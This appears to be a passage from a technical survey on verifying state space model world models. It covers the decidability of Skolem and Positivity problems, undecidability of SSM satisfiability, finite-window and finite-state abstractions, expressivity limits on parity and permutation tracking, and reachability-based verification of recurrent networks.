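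The latents would need a bound too, since the model feeds them back even if the actions are fixed. This is difficult for discrete latents like Drama's, because once we fix the random numbers used for sampling, the latent is a step function of the state. Near a step, an arbitrarily small change in the state can switch the latent to another code. The ratio of the latent's jump to the change in the state has no finite bound, so the small-gain condition for differences cannot hold. The box does not depend on this ratio and still applies.

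## Can every question about such a model be decided, and at what cost?

The bounds in the earlier sections can prove the door property, but when a bound fails to prove it, the property may still hold. A question is decidable if one decision procedure stops with the correct answer for every model. For two simple questions about linear recurrences, nobody has found such a procedure or shown that none exists. For whole SSMs there is a proof that none exists, unless we limit the length of the inputs or the precision of the numbers.

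### A recurrence that runs without inputs

When a fixed core runs without inputs, its state is $h_t = A^t h_0$. Karimov and colleagues recount that Kannan and Lipton showed in the 1980s that, if all the core's entries are fractions, which a computer can store exactly, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the state ever equals a given point. Polynomial time means that the running time grows at most like a fixed power of the size of the problem.

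Two questions about a single output $y_t = CA^th_0$ are much harder. The Skolem Problem is to decide whether the output is ever exactly 0, and the Positivity Problem is to decide whether it is at least 0 at every step. The outputs satisfy a linear recurrence, in which each term is a fixed combination of earlier ones. The order of the sequence is the number of earlier terms needed, which is at most the number of coordinates in the state.

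A core with two coordinates shows why simulation does not settle such questions. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h_0 = (1, 0),$$

and let the output be the first coordinate. It runs 1, 0.6, −0.28, −0.936 and so on. The matrix rotates the state by an angle that is not a fraction of a full turn, so the output comes as close to 0 as we like. To prove that it never equals 0, note that $5^t y_t$ is the real part of $(3+4i)^t$, a whole number. The square of $3+4i$ is $-7+24i$, whose two parts leave the same remainders on division by 5 as 3 and 4. Every higher power therefore leaves these remainders too, and a number with remainder 3 is not 0.

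No known method finds such a proof for every sequence. By the Skolem–Mahler–Lech theorem, the zeros of any linear recurrence sequence form finitely many arithmetic progressions plus a finite set of exceptions. An algorithm by Berstel and Mignotte finds the progressions. The known proofs that the set of exceptions is finite give no bound on the position of the last one, so there is no known point at which a search that has found no zero can stop.

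Bacik, Karimov and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences*, give the state of the field as of July 2026:

| Question | Decidable | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output ever equal 0? | up to order 4 | from order 5 |
| Is it never negative? | up to order 5 | from order 6 |
| Is it never negative, if no eigenvalue repeats? | up to order 9 | from order 10 |
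| Is it never negative from some step on, if no eigenvalue repeats? | every order | – |

Each Mamba channel has 16 state coordinates, so real cores can lie well beyond these limits. Two 2026 papers published after the survey, Bacik's *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* and *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions*, still describe the Skolem Problem as open. The geometric version is also open. According to *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem* (2026), nobody knows how to decide whether a state in five dimensions ever enters a given four-dimensional subspace.

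Recent progress at low orders has been in speed. *On the Complexity of the Skolem Problem at Low Orders* (2025) gives a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for sequences of order at most 4. Its running time grows exponentially with the order, which seems unavoidable.

For higher orders, several procedures work if certain conjectures about numbers are true. One searches for a zero and, in parallel, for a divisor like the 5 in the example, whose remainders rule out a zero. Skolem conjectured that one of the two searches always succeeds if no eigenvalue repeats and the sequence is also extended backwards in time. Without the extension, both searches can fail. The sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ... contains no zero, but the term before it is 0. The remainders for any divisor repeat in a cycle that includes this 0, so every divisor divides some later term, and no divisor can be used to prove that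 the forward sequence has no zero. Handling the forward sequence alone requires a second conjecture. If either conjecture is false, the procedure may run forever, but any answer it gives is still correct.

Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026), in *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem*, instead propose an upper bound on the position of the last zero, which would follow from a strengthened conjecture about the gaps between prime numbers. For a sequence whose order, coefficients and starting values are at most 12, the bound has about $10^{129}$ digits. Bacik calls the resulting algorithm impractical and notes that, unlike the parallel search, it could give wrong answers if the conjecture failed.

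The Positivity Problem is at least as hard as the Skolem Problem, because if the terms $y_t$ are whole numbers, the sequence $y_t^2 - 1$ also satisfies a linear recurrence and is never negative exactly when $y_t$ is never 0. Bacik and colleagues add that a procedure for deciding positivity at order 6 would imply substantial new results on how closely fractions can approximate certain numbers.

### Stability leaves the exact questions open

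Making the core stable does not make either problem easier. Multiplying every entry of $A$ by 0.001 multiplies the output at step $t$ by $0.001^t$, which leaves its zeros and signs unchanged. A small enough positive factor makes any core stable, so a procedure for stable cores would solve both problems for all cores.

*Skolem and Positivity Completeness of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Vahanwala, 2023) proves that the difficulty also persists for ergodic Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between finitely many states with fixed probabilities. It is ergodic if, for some fixed $n$, it can get from any state to any other in exactly $n$ steps. Its matrix then has the eigenvalue 1, and all its other eigenvalues have absolute value below 1, so the probabilities settle at long-run values. Vahanwala turns any Skolem or positivity question of order $k$ into the question of whether the probability of being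 in a certain state of an ergodic chain with $k+1$ states ever equals (for Skolem) or falls below (for positivity) a given threshold. For a chain that models the robot's room, this could be the probability that the door is open.

Vahanwala's threshold is exactly the long-run probability, which makes the question hard. Suppose instead that the threshold is 0.5 away from an output's long-run value, and that the output at step $t$ is within $5\cdot0.9^t$ of that value. From step 22 onwards the output is too close to its long-run value to cross the threshold, so we only need to compute the earlier values.

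Some other restrictions make exact questions decidable. *Model Checking Markov Chains as Distribution Transformers* (Aghamov, Baier and colleagues, 2024) shows how to decide a broad class of properties over time for Markov chains when at most three of the nonzero eigenvalues have absolute value below 1. *Deciding ω-Regular Properties on Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Almagor, Karimov and colleagues, 2020) allows any number of coordinates if the matrix is diagonalizable, as in S4D and the LRU. Its procedure decides properties that do not depend on any finite number of early steps, such as whether an output is positive infinitely often. It cannot tell whether the output is ever positive, because that may depend on a single early step.

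### Does any input make the model accept?

A whole SSM receives inputs and applies nonlinear functions, so questions about it have to cover every input sequence. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) studies models that read a word, which is a finite sequence of letters from a finite alphabet. Each layer has a linear recurrent core followed by a small network of ReLU units. The model accepts the word if its output after the last letter is exactly 1. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a given model accepts any word.

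Many safety questions have this form. In the robot example, each letter could be a position paired with an action. We then extend the door model so that it outputs 1 exactly when it predicts an open door while the robot is in the zone. The door property holds if and only if the extended model accepts no word.

Alsmann and Lange prove that no procedure can answer this for all models. They start from a Minsky machine, a very simple computer with a finite list of internal states and two counters. It can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter that is above 0, or test whether a counter is 0. Minsky proved that no procedure can decide for every such machine whether it ever reaches its final state. Alsmann and Lange build an SSM that accepts a word exactly when the word describes a complete run of a given machine:

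1. Each letter names an action and the internal state that the machine enters. A word is therefore a claimed run, and the model only has to check it.
2. The first layer converts each addition into 1, each subtraction into −1 and each test into 0, and adds these numbers up in two coordinates with eigenvalue 1. The coordinates then hold the counters.
3. The second layer recovers the machine's previous internal state. Each internal state has its own coordinate, which receives 1 when the machine enters that state and 0 otherwise, with the update $h_t = h_{t-1}/4 + x_t$. If the last two inputs were 0 and 0, the coordinate is at most 1/12. If they were 1 and then 0, it lies between 1/4 and 1/3. After 0 and then 1 it lies between 1 and 13/12, and after two 1s between 5/4 and 4/3. These ranges do not overlap, so a ReLU network can read off the earlier input.
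4. The ReLU network after the second layer checks that the machine's rules allow each move, that no counter has become negative, and that a counter is 0 when the word claims so. It outputs 0 for a valid step and a positive number for an invalid one.
5. The third layer adds up these outputs, again with eigenvalue 1. The model accepts if the total is 0 and the last letter names the final state.

The model accepts some word if and only if the machine reaches its final state, so a procedure for satisfiability would also solve Minsky's problem. All the cores are fixed and diagonal, with eigenvalues 1, 1/4 and 0. A verifier can read all the eigenvalues from the parameters but still cannot decide whether the model accepts some word, because the nonlinear functions between the cores test the values the cores compute.

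Satisfiability remains undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the word's length, because a counter can grow by at most 1 per letter and a number of size $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits.

### What the decidable cases cost

Satisfiability becomes decidable if we limit either the length of the word or the number of bits. The table gives Alsmann and Lange's results. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those it can solve using polynomial memory. NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE are defined the same way, but with exponential limits. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as everything in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

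| Restriction | Fixed core | Gated diagonal core |
|---|---|---|
| None | undecidable | undecidable |
| Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | undecidable | undecidable |
| Maximum length, in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Maximum length, in binary | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Constant number of bits | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete (6 bits or more) |
| Number of bits as part of the problem, in unary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
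| Number of bits as part of the problem, in binary | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

The number 1,000 takes 1,000 strokes in unary but only ten digits in binary. Complexity theory measures the resources a computation uses relative to the length of its input, so the same search looks exponentially more demanding when the numbers are written in binary.

A model that stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits has only finitely many possible states. For example, two layers with 16 coordinates each, stored in 32 bits per coordinate, take up 1,024 bits, which allows $2^{1024}$ (about $10^{308}$) combinations. If the model accepts a word with more letters than that, some combination must occur twice, and the model still accepts the word if we delete the letters between the two occurrences. An algorithm therefore only needs to try words up to that length, storing just the current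 states and a letter count. This takes little memory, but it can take an astronomical amount of time.

This argument does not depend on the recurrence being linear. It also works for the nonlinear gated network in the Dreamer agents, provided that one step of the network takes polynomial time and the state has a fixed number of bits. The NP bound for words of limited length requires only that a computer can run the model quickly on a proposed word. Neither upper bound gives linear recurrences a worst-case advantage.

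The lower bounds do depend on the kind of core. For gated cores, Alsmann and Lange translate formulas of a temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "the door stays closed until someone presses the switch", into SSMs. To track "$p$ until $q$", the model reads the word backwards and updates a coordinate by

$$h_t = p_t\,h_{t-1} + q_t,$$

then caps the result at 1. Here $p_t$ and $q_t$ are 1 if the condition holds at that step and 0 if not. The decay factor $p_t$ keeps or erases the memory depending on the input, which a fixed core cannot do. For fixed cores, they prove only NP-hardness, using a puzzle in which one has to choose columns of a matrix that add up to a given vector. A core with eigenvalue 1 adds the chosen columns. It is an open question whether fixed cores are really easier or whether a cleverer proof would close the gap.

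Alsmann and Lange had earlier worked with Sälzer on the same problem for transformer encoders, and they describe the two sets of results as similar. The reasons for decidability differ, however, because a transformer rereads all of its earlier inputs at each step instead of compressing them into a state of fixed size. Limiting the number of bits per value therefore does not by itself limit its memory, so the argument about repeated states does not apply directly. Limiting the length of the text makes the problem decidable for both architectures.

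### Undecidable even when the core forgets quickly

Gated cores with unlimited precision are no easier to decide questions about when they are stable, even though the counters in the undecidability proof need eigenvalue 1. This follows from a puzzle that Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. Given a list of tiles, each with one word on top and another at the bottom, the puzzle is to decide whether we can lay one or more tiles in a row, with repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom rows spell the same word.

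Write the words with the digits 1 and 2, and let a core store the top row as a decimal number $p$ and the bottom row as $q$. To place a tile with 12 on top and 1 at the bottom in front of the existing row, the core computes

$$p \leftarrow \frac{p}{100} + 0.12, \qquad q \leftarrow \frac{q}{10} + 0.1.$$

Suppose the row contains one tile, with 1 on top and 21 at the bottom. The top and bottom rows, read as decimals, are $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.21$. Placing a tile with 12 on top and 1 at the bottom in front of the first makes both numbers 0.121. A ReLU network can compute the output $1-|p-q|$, which is 1 when the rows match and smaller otherwise. A procedure for satisfiability would therefore solve Post's puzzle.

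No decay factor in this core exceeds 0.1 and its state never exceeds 0.23, so it would count as extremely stable by any of the earlier tests. The difficulty comes from requiring $p$ and $q$ to agree in every digit, since the digits far to the right preserve the entire past. The construction needs a gated core because the decay factor depends on the length of the word on the tile.

### How a margin makes the check finite

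If we ignore small differences, a stable core needs to remember only the recent past. Take a core whose decay factors never exceed 0.9 and whose inputs keep each coordinate between −5 and 5. Two runs with different histories then differ by at most 10 in any coordinate. If they receive the same inputs from now on, the difference after $N$ steps is at most $10\cdot0.9^N$. It is below 0.01 once

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(10/0.01)}{-\ln 0.9} \approx 65.6.$$

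The last 66 inputs therefore determine the state to within 0.01, whatever came before.

Suppose the robot's memory starts at 0 and the model predicts an open door when one coordinate exceeds 0.5. We run the core on every sequence of at most 66 inputs that ends with the robot in the zone. If the coordinate never exceeds 0.49, longer sequences cannot bring it above 0.5 either, so the door property holds for sequences of every length. If it exceeds 0.5 on some sequence, that sequence is a counterexample. If its largest value lies between 0.49 and 0.5, we repeat the check with a smaller tolerance and longer sequences. This procedure always stops unless the upper limit of the values the coordinate can take is exactly 0.5.

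Enumerating the input sequences also takes a great deal of computation. With two possible inputs per step, there are about $7\times10^{19}$ sequences of length 66, and with five there are about $10^{46}$. For a single linear output of a fixed core, the kernel sum gives the answer without enumeration, so the enumeration argument matters mainly for gated cores and for models whose output is a nonlinear function of the state.

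We can also round each coordinate of the state to the nearest multiple of 0.002 after every step. The total error then stays below $0.001/(1-0.9) = 0.01$, by the earlier bound on rounding errors. There are 5,001 such multiples between −5 and 5, so for one coordinate a computer can easily follow every transition between them, which gives a finite-state abstraction of the core. For 16 coordinates, there are about $10^{59}$ combinations. Rounding therefore takes less computation than enumerating inputs when the state is small and the memory is long, and more when the state is large and the memory is short.

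The rest of the network makes the check longer. If the layers after the core can amplify a difference by a factor of a million, the tolerance for the state must be a million times smaller, which adds 131 inputs to the window. In a stack of two such cores, each of the last 66 inputs to the second core depends on a window of inputs to the first, so the lengths of the two windows add.

In a rollout, the last 66 inputs, which include the model's own latents, still determine the state to within the tolerance. If the latents are discrete, as in *Drama*, we can in principle list every sequence. But the list includes sequences that the model would never generate, such as one in which the robot jumps from the switch into the zone. The check may therefore report violations that no rollout can produce.

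The argument breaks down as the decay factors approach 1, because the number of past inputs it needs grows without limit. With the same range and tolerance, a factor of 0.99 requires the last 688 inputs and a factor of 0.999 the last 6,905. For an eigenvalue of 1, as in the counters of the Minsky machine, no finite number is enough. Mamba has the same problem when its timescale can come arbitrarily close to zero. Humphries and Midgley's model with the limited timescale would need a window of about 7,600 inputs. For their softplus model, the certified lower bound on the timescale is so small that a coordinate with decay rate 1 would need a window of roughly $7\times10^{21}$ inputs. The question remains decidable in principle because the window is finite, but a sequence of that length is too long for any computer to read in practice.

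## What can these recurrences not keep track of?

If a core forgets at a guaranteed rate, a verifier only has to consider a window of recent inputs, so it can check the core in finite time. But a world model may have to remember a fact from before any such window. Whether a diagonal core can retain that fact depends on which decay factors its inputs can produce.

### A door and a light

Suppose that a green button now opens the robot's door, a red button shuts it, and the door otherwise stays as it is. Engineers call a memory for such a door a latch or a flip-flop. A single number can store it with the update $h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + b$, where 1 means open, 0 means shut, and the input determines $a$ and $b$:

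| Input | Decay factor $a$ | Write $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Green button | 0 | 1 |
| Red button | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 |

No non-negative factor $a$ other than 1 works in the last row. If the last button was green in one run and red in another, and both runs then wait for $n$ steps, their states differ by $a^n$. If $a$ is below 1, this difference shrinks until no readout of limited precision can tell the runs apart. If $a$ is above 1, it grows until the numbers overflow. A memory with $a = 0.99$ therefore eventually predicts that the door is closed when it is still open.

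Mamba's decay factors never reach 0 or 1 in exact arithmetic, so Mamba can only approximate this table unless rounding makes a factor exactly 1.

Now add a light with one switch, which turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. To predict the light, a model has to know whether the number of presses so far is odd or even, which computer scientists call the parity. During a run of presses, the scalar update satisfies

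$$h_{t+1} - h_t = a\,(h_t - h_{t-1}),$$

so each change of the state is $a$ times the previous change. If $a$ is positive, all changes have the same sign, and the state creeps towards a limit or runs off in one direction. If $a$ lies between −1 and 0, the state swings back and forth by less and less, and below −1 the swings grow. Only $a = -1$ gives a steady alternation. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, use $h_t = 1 - h_{t-1}$ for a press and $h_t = h_{t-1}$ otherwise, so the state runs 0, 1, 0, 1.

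A core with the factor 1 could instead count the presses, and the next layer could compute whether the count is odd. The count then grows without limit, and the layer has to compute a function that jumps at every whole number. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, consider this very difficult for ordinary network layers, especially after normalization.

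The factor −1 must also depend on the input. A fixed core with eigenvalue −1 follows $h_t = -h_{t-1} + x_t$ and flips the sign of its state at every step, whether or not there is a press. Two presses at steps 1 and 2 leave the state at 0, but two presses at steps 1 and 3 leave it at 2.

### Star-free languages

Sarrof and colleagues determined exactly which finite-state memories a gated diagonal core can provide when its factors are never negative. They state the result in terms of languages, which are sets of words. A language is regular if a machine with finitely many states can recognize it. A regular language is star-free if we can build it from single letters, the empty word and the empty set by joining words together and using "and", "or" and "not", without the star operation, which repeats words any number of times.

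The button sequences that leave the door open form a star-free language. Each is any sequence, then green, then any sequence that contains no red, and "any sequence" can be written without a star as the complement of the empty set. A language can be star-free even if its obvious definition uses repetition. For example, the words 01, 0101, 010101 and so on are exactly those that start with 0, end with 1 and contain neither 00 nor 11. The sequences that leave the light off do not form a star-free language, because recognizing them requires counting modulo 2. In general, a regular language fails to be star-free exactly when its machine has to count modulo some number.

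SSMs with non-negative, input-dependent decay factors can model a regular language at every length if and only if it is star-free. This theorem assumes that the state has a fixed number of digits after the point but allows any number before it.

For the positive half, Sarrof and colleagues use Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem that every finite-state machine can be built from a cascade of latches and machines whose moves are all reversible, such as the toggle. Star-free languages need only the latches, and stacked SSM layers can implement a cascade of latches. For the negative half, they feed the model only presses. The first layer's state then converges or grows steadily in one direction, so its normalized output settles. The second layer therefore receives an almost constant input and settles too. The same happens in each later layer, so the final output stops changing with each press.

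Real computers use floating-point numbers, which limit the digits on both sides of the point. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, give a short proof for this case:

1. With a non-negative factor, multiplying, adding and rounding all preserve order: if one state is at most as large as another, it still is after the update.
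2. Any sequence of such updates therefore preserves order as well.
3. If we repeat the same sequence, the state can only keep rising or keep falling. There are finitely many floating-point numbers, so it eventually stops, and a toggle never stops.

The conclusion depends on the number format. Nowak and colleagues show that the same recurrence can compute parity with unsigned integers that wrap around. For example, if an 8-bit state starts at 0 and each press adds 128, the state alternates between 128 and 0, because 256 wraps to 0.

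To test the theory, Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba on 27 formal languages. Eighteen were regular, 11 of them star-free, and the other nine required unbounded counters. At each position the model had to predict every letter that could come next, and a word counted as correct only if all its predictions were right. Training words had up to 50 letters and test words up to 100. Mamba learned all the star-free languages and stayed accurate on the longer words, but did poorly on the other regular languages. It learned the counter languages up to the training length but often failed on longer words, where transformers did better. The LSTM, an older nonlinear recurrent network, solved all 27.

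On a separate latch task, a one-layer Mamba reached zero error after about 1,400 training steps, while transformers in an earlier study still made occasional mistakes after 10,000. Mamba is therefore a good choice for the robot's door but a bad one for the light.

### Composing permutations

Some things are harder to keep track of than parity. Suppose the room has five crates and the robot can swap any two of them. To locate crate 5 after many swaps, a model has to combine the swaps in order, since swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives a different arrangement from the reverse order. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) study this task, which they call permutation composition, in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, and show that following chess moves, written as pairs of squares, is at least as hard.

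S4 and Mamba provably belong to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input is. The circuits may use gates that check whether at least $k$ of their inputs are 1, and the number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length.

The proof unrolls the recurrence, which makes the state a sum of products of the core's matrices. Each product is a power of one matrix if the core is fixed, and a product of numbers in each coordinate if the core is diagonal and gated. Circuits of fixed depth can compute both if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the length. Permuting five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that includes every problem such circuits can solve. If the two classes differ, as most complexity theorists believe, no S4 or Mamba network with a fixed number of layers can follow the crates through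 swap sequences of every length. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) reaches the same conclusion when the number of bits may grow polynomially with the length.

Mamba fails on the light because of the sign of its decay factors. The TC⁰ argument does not explain this failure, since parity is in TC⁰. The crates are hard because diagonal matrices act on each coordinate separately.

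Merrill and colleagues tested networks on multiplying sequences of elements from three groups, each with 60 elements, and recorded how many layers each architecture needed for 90% accuracy. An ordinary recurrent network needed only one layer at every sequence length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew for the two groups in which the order of multiplication matters, although TC⁰ circuits can compute the products in one of these groups. S4 and Mamba never needed more layers than the transformer, so they approximated the task somewhat better.

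Nowak and colleagues object that the theorem assumes the whole sequence is evaluated at once, whereas a computer running the recurrence rounds after every step, which can give a different result. They construct an update with a linear formula, using integers that the computer clamps to the range from $-c$ to $c$. Subtracting $c$, clamping and adding $c$ again turns every negative number into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. With $c = 10$, −3 becomes −13, then −10, then 0. The clamping supplies the nonlinearity that the formula lacks, so such a recurrence can simulate any finite-state machine, a capability that someone who verified only the written formula would miss.

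### Negative, complex and reflected memories

The simplest fix is to let the factors be negative. Grazzi and colleagues extended the range of these factors in Mamba from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 1. After training on sequences of up to 40 bits, the original model did no better than chance at computing the parity of longer ones, while the modified model was perfectly accurate up to 256 bits. Language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters trained with the wider range performed about as well as the originals.

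Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, write the new factor as $2\lambda_t - 1$, where $\lambda_t$ is Mamba's usual decay factor. With this change, a timescale near zero still preserves the state, $\lambda_t = \tfrac12$ erases it, and a very large timescale flips its sign instead of overwriting it.

After the repair, a Mamba state is no longer guaranteed to stay between its smallest and largest targets. The repair leaves the write's weight at $1-\lambda_t$, so at a very large timescale the update is close to $h_t = -h_{t-1} + c_t$. Targets that alternate between 1 and −1 then make the state grow in magnitude without limit, through 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on. To bound the state, a verifier would have to show that this sequence of targets never occurs, or that the model limits its timescale.

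A recurrence with negative factors can count modulo 2 but not modulo 3. One with complex factors of absolute value 1 can do both, because a coordinate that turns by a third of a circle at each press returns to its starting point after three presses. Shakerinava and colleagues show that if each update is diagonal and the input sets the angles, one layer of such a core can track a group at finite precision if and only if the order of operations in the group does not matter.

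Two steps of their proof are relevant to verification. First, they show that a coordinate that shrinks, grows or drifts under some input doesn't help track a group, because another core can do the same job with that coordinate held constant. Second, the remaining coordinates only rotate, and all rotations in one coordinate must have the same centre, since otherwise the state can grow without bound. Suppose one switch applies $h \mapsto 1-h$ and another applies $h \mapsto -h$, which are rotations about $1/2$ and $0$. Pressing the first and then the second gives $h \mapsto h-1$, so each repeat of the pair moves the state by another $-1$.

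More layers help because an earlier layer can control how a later one updates. With three crates, every arrangement results from an optional swap followed by a cyclic shift. A first layer can track whether the number of swaps is odd by multiplying its state by −1 at each swap. A second layer can rotate its state by a third of a circle for each shift, in a direction set by the first layer's state. In general, $k$ layers suffice exactly when the group splits into a chain of $k$ parts, within each of which the order of moves does not matter. The group for five crates has no such chain of any length, so no stack of these cores can track them. Unlike the result of Merrill and colleagues, this one does not depend on a conjecture.

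Shakerinava and colleagues also trained networks on sequences of up to 60 steps and tested them on up to 1,000. The table gives the longest test length at which a one-layer network stayed above 90% accuracy. AUSSM is a core whose complex factors always have absolute value 1.

| Task | Mamba | Mamba with negative factors | AUSSM | Nonlinear recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | failed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
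| Counting modulo 6 | failed | failed | 940 | 1,000 |
| Counting modulo 60 | failed | failed | 240 | failed |
| Permuting three objects | failed | failed | failed | 1,000 |

Small errors in the learned angles may explain why AUSSM's range falls as the number of positions on the circle rises. Two layers of AUSSM could in theory permute three objects, but they also failed when trained in the ordinary way. When the researchers started training close to a hand-built solution, the network learned it and worked on sequences at least four times as long as those in training.

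Mamba-3 also uses complex factors. Lahoti and colleagues report that it solved arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 and a version of Mamba-3 without the rotation did no better than guessing. Mamba-3's factors still have an absolute value below 1, so a count fades unless the timescale stays close to zero.

To track the crates, the matrix has to mix coordinates. In two dimensions, the reflection $I - 2kk^\top$ with $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$ swaps the two coordinates. Products of reflections can produce every permutation, because every permutation is a series of swaps. The original DeltaNet cannot reflect, because its matrices have no negative eigenvalues. Grazzi and colleagues allow eigenvalues down to −1 and prove that products of these matrices can recognize every regular language. DeltaProduct, a 2025 extension, multiplies several such matrices at each step, and the number is adjustable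 because each extra factor takes more computation. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) adds such reflections to a single Mamba-3 block.

A reflection never increases the length of the state, so one simple bound still holds. But the coordinates no longer evolve independently, so a coordinate's memory is no longer determined by a single factor.

Most of these tests give the model every action and require it to output the complete state. A world model usually receives observations of only part of the room, and an occasional observation of a crate may correct an earlier mistake. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) studies a setting closer to this one, in which records of running programs contain both actions and partial views of the program's state.

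### The conflict between remembering and proving

Guaranteed forgetting makes a core easy to check, but it also erases the position of the door. If one run has green and the other has red, the difference between their states disappears after a long enough wait, like any other difference between states.

To keep the fact forever, the core must multiply the stored state by a factor of absolute value 1 at each waiting step, so bounds that assume the state fades no longer hold.

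How much this weakens a proof depends on the kind of memory. A latch erases its old state at each button press, which also removes any accumulated error, and the state stays between its targets. A toggle never erases its state, so errors can accumulate. If the write at each press is wrong by up to 0.001 and the errors alternate in sign, they can add up to 0.5 after 500 presses, which is enough to confuse on with off. If training gives a factor of −0.999 instead of −1, the gap between on and off shrinks to 1% of its original size after about 4,600 presses. Unlike the earlier tanh memory, a linear core cannot pull a slightly wrong value back into place.

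One solution is to prove the property only up to the planner's horizon, because a holding factor of 0.9999 still retains about 90% of the stored value after 1,000 steps.

### Replacing the core by a finite machine

A verifier can avoid some of these difficulties by replacing the core with a finite-state abstraction. Grazzi and colleagues define when a linear layer implements a finite machine exactly. There must be a map from the core's states onto the machine's states such that updating the core and then applying the map always gives the same result as applying the map and then updating the machine.

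For a core that forgets uniformly, the natural machine stores a window of recent inputs, and the map holds to within a small error. This machine cannot represent the door, however large the window, because once the window contains no button presses, the machine is in the same state whichever button was pressed last.

The latch needs two states, "open" and "shut", and is exact on sequences of any length. In a gated core whose inputs either overwrite a coordinate or leave it alone, the coordinate's value depends only on the last input that overwrote it. A machine that tracks the coordinate therefore needs one state for each input that can overwrite it, plus one for the start.

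With the latch, a computer can check the door property by listing every combination of a square and a door state that the robot can reach from the start. A room with 100 squares has only 200 combinations. In the model with the fading memory, a long enough walk from the switch made the prediction safe, but distance doesn't help with the latch or with the real door. The property now holds only if the robot has to press the red button on every route from the green button to the danger zone.

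Toggles also give small exact machines, as do rotations about a common centre by a rational fraction of a full turn. Repeating a rotation by any other angle visits infinitely many states in exact arithmetic. If a trained core rotates by a third of a circle at each step with an error of 0.001 radians, a three-state machine describes it for about 1,000 steps in the same direction. By then, the accumulated error has moved the core's state to the midpoint between two neighbouring states of the machine.

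The state of a trained Mamba latch also fades slowly while nobody presses a button. An abstraction for long runs therefore needs either a timer alongside the stored bit or a proof that somebody presses a button before the state crosses the threshold.

Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026) prove in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* that SSMs with fixed-width numbers can recognize only regular languages, so in principle each has an equivalent finite-state machine. Nowak and colleagues describe the machine for a whole stack as a cascade, in which the states of the lower layers determine the inputs of the higher ones. The practical obstacle is the machine's size, as the earlier count of a small stack's possible states shows. Far fewer states may be reachable, but a verifier would have to prove that the others are unreachable before leaving them out.

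## Are they easier to verify in practice than nonlinear recurrent networks and transformers?

Existing verifiers enclose the possible states in boxes or polyhedra, translate the question into linear constraints for an optimizer, or look for an invariant set. They rarely try to build a finite-state machine equivalent to the whole network. The proofs below for nonlinear recurrent networks mostly cover a few dozen memory units or fewer and at most 20 steps. A fixed linear core makes a single layer much easier to verify, but a deep stack or a rollout removes most of the advantage. A gated core can be harder for exact methods than a simple nonlinear network.

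### One length at a time

The oldest approach to verifying recurrent networks is unrolling, which copies the network once for each time step and feeds each copy's memory into the next, giving an ordinary network without a loop. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, point out that unrolling a network with $n$ memory units over $t$ steps adds $(t-1)n$ units, and that the time for exact verification can grow exponentially with the number of units. On one small network, the unrolling tool RNSVerify failed to answer a question covering 180 time steps within 24 hours.

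In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) carry a set of possible states forward through time. They use star sets, which are like zonotopes except that the generators' coefficients must also satisfy a list of linear constraints. The algorithm can multiply a star set by a matrix and add a new input exactly. It can also apply a ReLU exactly if the ReLU's input has the same sign everywhere in the set. Otherwise it cuts the star in two where the input is 0 and continues with both pieces. With $n$ memory units there may be $2^{nT}$ stars after $T$ steps, which is about $10^{48}$ for 8 units and 20 steps.

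Tran and colleagues tested this on speaker-recognition networks that Jacoby and colleagues had trained. The question was whether a network still names the same speaker when every entry of its input changes by at most 0.01 at each step. On the smallest network, the hardest of the 25 test inputs gave these results:

| Steps | Stars in the output set | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 34 | 1.2 |
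| 15 | 377 | 19 |
| 20 | 4,181 | 378 |

The number of stars grows by about 62% per step. If that continued, there would be about $10^{37}$ stars after 180 steps. Some other inputs never needed more than one star. On average, the method was about ten times faster than RNSVerify at 20 steps.

Each answer holds for only one sequence length. For one input, the network's decision was safe at 5 and 15 steps but not at 10 or 20, so proving safety for a long sequence does not prove it for a shorter one.

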